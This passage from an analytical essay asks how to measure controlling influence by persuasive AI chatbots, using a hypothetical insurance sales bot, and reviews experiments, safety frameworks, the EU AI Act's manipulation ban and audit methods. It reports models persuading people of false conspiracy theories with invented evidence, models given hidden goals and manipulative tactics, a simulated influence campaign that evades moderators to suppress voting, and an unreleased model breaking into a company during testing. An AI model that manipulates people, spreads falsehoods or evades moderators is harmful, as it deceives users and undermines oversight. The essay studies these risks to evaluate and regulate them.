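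People can disapprove of how they are being influenced and still be persuaded. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants who saw the chatbot's instructions rated the campaign's methods as less acceptable than participants who saw only the AI label did, and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign. The chatbot still moved them by 6 points.

Successful influence may also change what people will accept, so researchers should ask the same question of people who have never used the chatbot. The two groups may well disagree. De Ridder and colleagues describe a study in which people who only imagined a nudge expected it to reduce their autonomy, whereas people who experienced it reported no such loss. Those who imagined the nudge may have misjudged how it would feel, or those who experienced it may not have noticed its effect on them.

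### Arguing for true and false claims

In the last test, the same system argues for true claims and for false ones. If it is equally persuasive for both, then what people end up believing depends on the system's goal and very little on the facts.

In the quiz, Claude corrected about 41% of people's errors when it argued for the right answer and spoiled about 22% of their right answers when it argued for the wrong one. By this measure, people were roughly twice as resistant to falsehood as to truth. Claude seemed slightly better at misleading people than at helping them when measured by the change in accuracy, which rose by 12 points in the first case and fell by 15 in the second. But people working alone got only 30% of the answers wrong, so there were far fewer errors to correct than right answers to spoil.

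The conspiracy experiments allow a more even comparison because people started near the middle of the scale. Costello and colleagues tested newer models in their fourth experiment and let them invent evidence.

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23 points | 17 points |
| Grok 4 | 21 points | 19 points |
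| Gemini 3 Pro | 16 points | 25 points |

Most of the theories were false, so if people could easily tell good evidence from bad, the numbers in the right-hand column would be much larger. They are larger for only one of three models. The fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories. In the first experiment, people rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them.

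Other measures are more encouraging. In that first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. People also seem to be more careful about what they tell others than about what they believe. Across the newer models, arguing against a theory lowered by 24 points the share of people who said they would publish a post supporting it, while arguing for one raised that share by no more than 9 points with any model.

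The geography teacher does badly on this test because her pupils would believe her whichever city she named. If a speaker convinces people equally well of true and false claims, they are relying on the speaker, but the result doesn't show whether the speaker deserves their trust. The test is fairer if the pupils have an atlas, because they would then keep believing a true claim and reject a false one.

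Teaching should also leave people better able to judge the next question alone. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) examines whether conversations with AI do this. Going by its title, they can make people's beliefs more accurate without lastingly improving their ability to work things out for themselves.

Since Ruth's decision has no right answer, researchers would have to vary how good the policy is. Suppose that 60% of customers buy a good policy after reading a complete and neutral leaflet, and 20% buy a bad one. If the chatbot sells the good policy to 70% and the bad one to 62%, the gap has fallen from 40 percentage points to 8. Customers may still be reasoning about what they hear, but their decisions now depend much less on the policy's quality.

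### A profile or a single score

These tests produce a profile for each influence. The figures below are invented, but they show how differently three familiar cases might come out.

| | Insurer's chatbot | Navigation app | Geography teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering range | 21 points | 80 points | 90 points |
| Steering range when people have help and a reason to resist | 9 points | 3 points | 4 points |
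| Extra people who reverse after disclosure | 22% | 1% | 0% |
| People who would accept the influence, knowing its strength | 35% | 95% | 98% |
| Does a bad case succeed as well as a good one? | Nearly | Yes, until drivers see the traffic | Yes, until pupils open an atlas |

Combining the rows into a single score requires weights, and the concept of control gives no basis for choosing them. The choice changes the ranking, since the teacher is the most controlling if the first row counts most, and the chatbot is if the second does. Acceptance affects whether control is wrong but doesn't reduce the amount of control. If we subtracted points for acceptance, a very effective hypnotist would get a low score for influence over a patient who had asked for help.

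The second row is the best candidate for a headline figure. It needs no weights, and it comes close to measuring how much the influencer controls the outcome even when the target tries to decide for herself. But it depends on how much help the researchers provide. If Ruth is alone with the chatbot, she has no independent adviser, so 21 points describes her situation better than 9. Anyone who publishes the second figure should also publish the first and say what help people had.

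A combined score would also be easy to improve without much reducing the chatbot's influence. The warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot less but left its influence about the same. If trust counted towards the score, a company could add a similar warning and report that its chatbot had become less controlling.

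## How companies and regulators test for controlling influence

If the insurer built its chatbot on a leading AI model, the model's developer would have tested the model for dangerous abilities before release. In the European Union, the chatbot would also have to comply with a ban on manipulative AI. Ruth's chat would probably pass the tests and comply with the ban, because both mainly cover serious harm or objectionable tactics, and the chatbot told her the truth and left her no worse off.

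### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by Google DeepMind staff, distinguishes two kinds of harm from AI persuasion. An outcome harm comes from what the person ends up believing or doing. For example, an AI system might give someone good reasons to eat more healthily but set off an eating disorder. A process harm comes from how the system tries to persuade them, whatever the result. A chatbot that makes a user doubt their own memory harms their ability to reason even if they ignore its advice.

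El-Sayed and colleagues think developers have focused too much on outcomes, which are hard to judge in advance. For example, advice to count calories may help one user but endanger another who is already underweight. However, a developer can look for manipulative tactics without knowing who the user is.

On their account, manipulation always involves process harm and rational persuasion never does. They sort the persuasive features of AI systems into six mechanisms and rank these by the risk of process harm. Deception and manipulative strategies such as threats are at the top. Building trust, seeming human and changing how a choice is presented are in the middle. Personalisation is at the bottom, because fitting a good reason to the listener needn't damage their reasoning. For example, someone recommending the train might mention its speed to a traveller in a hurry and its small carbon footprint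 to one who worries about the climate.

That seems right if the system would recommend the train anyway. But if a car company could have paid the same system to find each traveller an equally good reason to drive, the travellers' choices would depend on who paid. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking, which includes leaving out relevant information, as one way of changing how a choice is presented. But Ruth's chatbot uses what it knows about her concerns to pick which facts to present, and a ranking that scores cherry-picking and personalisation separately can miss their combined effect. El-Sayed and colleagues say that their ranking is "not an exact science", and accept that personalisation can make the more harmful tactics work better.

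### Google DeepMind's experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro that used this distinction, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their opinion of a public policy, divided an imaginary investment between a safe fund and a risky one, or compared two invented food supplements. Some then read cards that favoured one side, and the rest talked to the model, which had a hidden goal. The researchers told one version of the model to use particular manipulative tactics. They gave another version only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. This goal-only version resembles the insurer's chatbot, except that Ruth knew what the chatbot was selling.

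To measure outcomes, the researchers recorded whether people changed their beliefs and whether they would act on them, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. To measure the process, they had another AI model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency.

| Topic | Goal-only model compared with the cards | Effect of also telling the model to manipulate |
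|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Changed more people's beliefs and got more of them to agree to sign a petition | No significant difference |
| Finance | Changed more people's beliefs and got more of them to stake a bonus | Strengthened more people's existing beliefs, but changed no more people's minds |
| Health | Strengthened *fewer* people's existing beliefs | Changed more people's minds |

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one of the tactics when it was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it had only the goal. But the extra tactics didn't detectably persuade more people. Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change someone's beliefs, while those in which it maligned other groups were more likely to. These are correlations, and the model may have turned to guilt when somebody was already resisting.

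Counting tactics is therefore a poor way to measure how much influence a system has. It would also misrepresent Ruth's chat. The AI judge might flag the remarks about her son as an appeal to guilt, although they were true and relevant. The count would also miss the five omitted drawbacks, because leaving out drawbacks is not one of the eight tactics.

The outcome measure is more useful, but it understates the model's full effect because it compares the model with one-sided cards, which were also persuasive. In the health studies, the researchers presented the cards as reviews from a focus group, and people found them unusually convincing. This may partly explain why the model did badly there.

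Akbulut and colleagues don't report a steering range, but someone could probably calculate one from their data by comparing where people ended up under each of the model's goals. The model argued for a policy with some people and against it with others, and promoted the safe fund to some and the risky one to others. The calculation would have to be separate for each country, because results for Indian participants differed significantly from British or American results in 22 of 24 comparisons. Akbulut and colleagues also didn't test highly personalised techniques, which they leave to future research.

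### What the companies track

A safety framework is a company's policy on which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and the model's ability to act on its own. The company dropped persuasion in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says the risks of persuasion don't fit this definition.

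A tracked risk must also cause harm that is immediate or cannot be remedied. Political persuasion would often fail that condition too, since much of the change in opinion fades within months. OpenAI now relies on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Some critics objected to the change. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a problem for society and regulators.

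OpenAI has not returned persuasion to its list of tracked categories. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the company's November models, lists three: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does include tests for deceiving users, which involve coding and a broken search tool. These tests matter for honesty, but a chatbot could pass them all and still use true statements to persuade people to buy insurance.

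In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was replacing the framework. An unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and OpenAI had found that its next model might have reached the most serious level of hacking ability. Neither event gave OpenAI a reason to cover persuasion again.

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a "critical capability level" for manipulation, meaning a level of ability at which a model could do severe harm unless the company took precautions. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and this would be expected to add to harm on a severe scale. Google would then have to make a documented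 case that the model was safe before releasing it. The company calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

The first half of this definition comes close to premise 2, since a system that can substantially change what people do has considerable influence over the outcome. But Google doesn't give a figure for "substantially", and the requirement of severe harm excludes the insurer. The framework also treats manipulation as misuse by "threat actors", a term that doesn't really fit a firm selling a lawful policy. An independent commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the April update an improvement but objects that it still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

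Anthropic has tested whether a model can run a political influence campaign by itself. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* describes the test, which first appeared in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The model operates on simulated social media platforms, where it has to get past moderators and opponents. In one scenario, it tries to discourage people from voting by creating the appearance of a grassroots movement. Anthropic used a version of the model with less safety training than usual, to find out what it could do rather than what it would refuse to do.

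This test is useful for assessing a different danger, that one person with a good model could do the work of a whole propaganda office. It doesn't measure how many real voters would stay at home. El-Sayed and colleagues describe an earlier OpenAI test with a similar limit, a game called "Make Me Say", in which one AI system tries to get another, which is playing a human, to say a secret word without making it suspicious. A model might be very good at this game and much worse at selling insurance to Ruth, or the reverse.

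### The European ban

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned anyone from selling or using an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

1. *Technique.* It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. *Distorted behaviour.* It aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect.
3. *Impaired decision.* It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they wouldn't otherwise have made.
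4. *Significant harm.* This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The condition about technique was much narrower in an earlier draft, which covered only subliminal techniques (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023, *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*). In psychology, a stimulus is subliminal if it is too weak for someone to notice but strong enough to affect what they do. The European Commission's example was an inaudible sound that keeps a lorry driver on the road for longer than is safe.

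Bermúdez and colleagues argue that the psychological definition of "subliminal" makes a poor legal one. Subliminal effects seem to be weak and usually vanish within a tenth of a second. A sound that one driver can't hear may be audible to another, or to the same driver when he is less tired. Above all, the definition leaves out most of the AI influence that people worry about. For example, when Uber's drivers tried to stop work, the app showed some of them a fully readable message saying they were only a few dollars short of an arbitrary earnings target.

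The draft's explanatory notes supported a wider reading. They mentioned techniques that people aren't aware of and techniques that people can't control or resist even if they are aware of them. Including the second kind brings the law closer to the control objection, because it covers influence that is completely open. The final Act partly addresses the problem by adding manipulative and deceptive techniques to the ban, but it doesn't define either term.

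The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the ban help fill this gap, although they don't bind the courts. They distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, gives people relevant and accurate information, and leaves them able to judge it for themselves. They also make clear that significant harm can be financial. The Act doesn't require the company to have intended the harm.

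### Applying the ban to Ruth's chat

Suppose Ruth lived in Dublin and had the same conversation. The chatbot used no subliminal techniques and made only true statements. A regulator could still argue that it was manipulative, because the insurer set it up to choose whichever facts would sell the policy, and Ruth couldn't allow for drawbacks she had never heard of. The insurer could reply that it told her this was a sales conversation, and that customers expect salespeople to favour their own products. Under the guidelines, being open about the aim counts in the insurer's favour and leaving out relevant information counts against it, so either side could win.

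The conditions about behaviour and informed decisions are easier to test. In the invented figures for the insurer, 62% of customers bought the policy after the sales chat and 50% bought it after reading a neutral leaflet. A regulator could therefore establish that at least 12 customers in 100 made a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, without knowing which customers they were. The regulator would also have to show that the chat impaired their ability to make an informed decision, and the chat's failure to mention the policy's drawbacks is good evidence of that.

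Under the ban, as in Dahl's measure of power, it doesn't matter whether the insurer could also have used the chatbot to talk Ruth out of buying. So the ban could treat a chatbot that can only sell the same as one that can produce whichever result its owner wants.

Even if a court accepted everything else in the case against the insurer, the ban would not apply, because it requires significant harm and Ruth ended up no worse off. It might well apply to the same chat with a customer who stopped heating her house to pay the premiums. A separate ban in the Act, on systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, also requires significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues counted less serious effects in their experiments, partly because small harms to many individuals can add up to a large one for society.

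The ban's narrow scope is reasonable, because a law that punished every effective sales conversation with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover would be much too broad. European consumer law deals better with the missing drawbacks, because it forbids traders to leave out important information that the average consumer needs, whether or not the omission causes significant harm. But a company might be able to comply by sending Ruth a document with all ten facts after the chat, when she may already have made up her mind.

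In July 2025, the EU also published a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. For the most powerful models, every signatory has to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed the code, so it has promised to assess in Europe a risk that its own framework leaves out. The code is mainly about attempts to influence large populations or important decision-makers, and it applies to the model's developer, not the insurer. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the code, like the Act, defines manipulation mostly by its harmful results.

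### Effect, technique or neither

| Test or rule | Does it measure the effect on people? | Does it look at technique? | What it would miss in Ruth's chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues' measures of belief and behaviour | Yes | No | Whether the insurer could have got the opposite result |
| Akbulut and colleagues' count of tactics | No | Yes | The missing drawbacks |
| Google's manipulation level | Yes, where severe harm would follow | Only in general terms | Influence that does no severe harm |
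| OpenAI's tracked categories | No | No | All of it |
| Anthropic's campaign test | No, the platforms are simulated | No, it tests whether the model can run a campaign | The effect on a real customer |
| The EU ban | Yes | Yes | Influence that does no significant harm |

None of these tests would produce the profile of measures needed to distinguish the insurer's chatbot from a navigation app or a geography teacher. Most also examine a model before its release, when nobody knows what the insurer will tell it to sell.

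### What an outside auditor would need

Someone has to examine the system that customers actually use. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains that in November 2026 the company began letting four outside organisations work on its premises. They are assessing its models' behaviour, its safeguards and its monitoring. A similar arrangement could work for persuasion, but much of the evidence would be outside the developer. The developer may be able to see what the chatbot wrote to Ruth, but only the insurer knows whether she bought the policy.

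An auditor of the insurer's chatbot would need:

- every instruction and sales target the system has had, with dates;
- complete conversations, including the replies it considered and rejected, and the scores it gave them;
- whatever it knew or guessed about each customer;
- what each customer did afterwards, including cancellations and complaints;
- records of any experiments, showing how the company assigned people to each version.

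The rejected replies may be the most revealing item. Suppose the software drafted an answer saying that Ruth's premium could rise, predicted that this answer would lose the sale, and sent her a different one. The published conversation would show only a helpful answer, but the rejected draft would give the auditor almost direct evidence of how the software chose which reasons to give her.

With a working copy of the system, an auditor could also give the opening messages of 1,000 real customers to three versions, one instructed to sell, one to dissuade and one only to inform. If the selling version warned 4% of customers that the premium could rise, while the informing version warned 70%, the instructions would clearly be affecting what customers are told. This test puts no customer at risk and detects effects that counting tactics can't. But it works only for the start of a conversation,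 because a customer's next message depends on the reply she has just read. It also doesn't show whether the warning would have changed anyone's decision.

For that, the auditor needs customers who got different treatment for reasons unrelated to who they are. The best source is a randomised experiment, and companies that try out several sales pitches may already have run one. If the insurer hasn't, a change in what its chatbot promotes could serve as a rough substitute. Suppose the insurer switched the chatbot from promoting the care policy to promoting the annuity on 1 March. Of the customers who opened the chat in the fortnight before, 62% bought the care policy, compared with 45% in the fortnight after. The switch seems to account for the difference of 17 percentage points.

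This figure could be too high if the insurer also changed its advertising on 1 March and attracted different customers. The auditor could check for this by comparing what the two groups of customers said before the chatbot made any recommendation. The figure could also understate the steering range, because a chatbot designed to promote the annuity isn't designed to put as many people as possible off the care policy.

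The auditor also has to make sure the copy is the system Ruth used. An insurer could hand over a tamer version, or change the system's instructions the week before the audit. The auditor could give the copy some old conversations and compare its replies with the ones customers received. This would expose a crude substitution, as long as the insurer hadn't been able to edit the records first.
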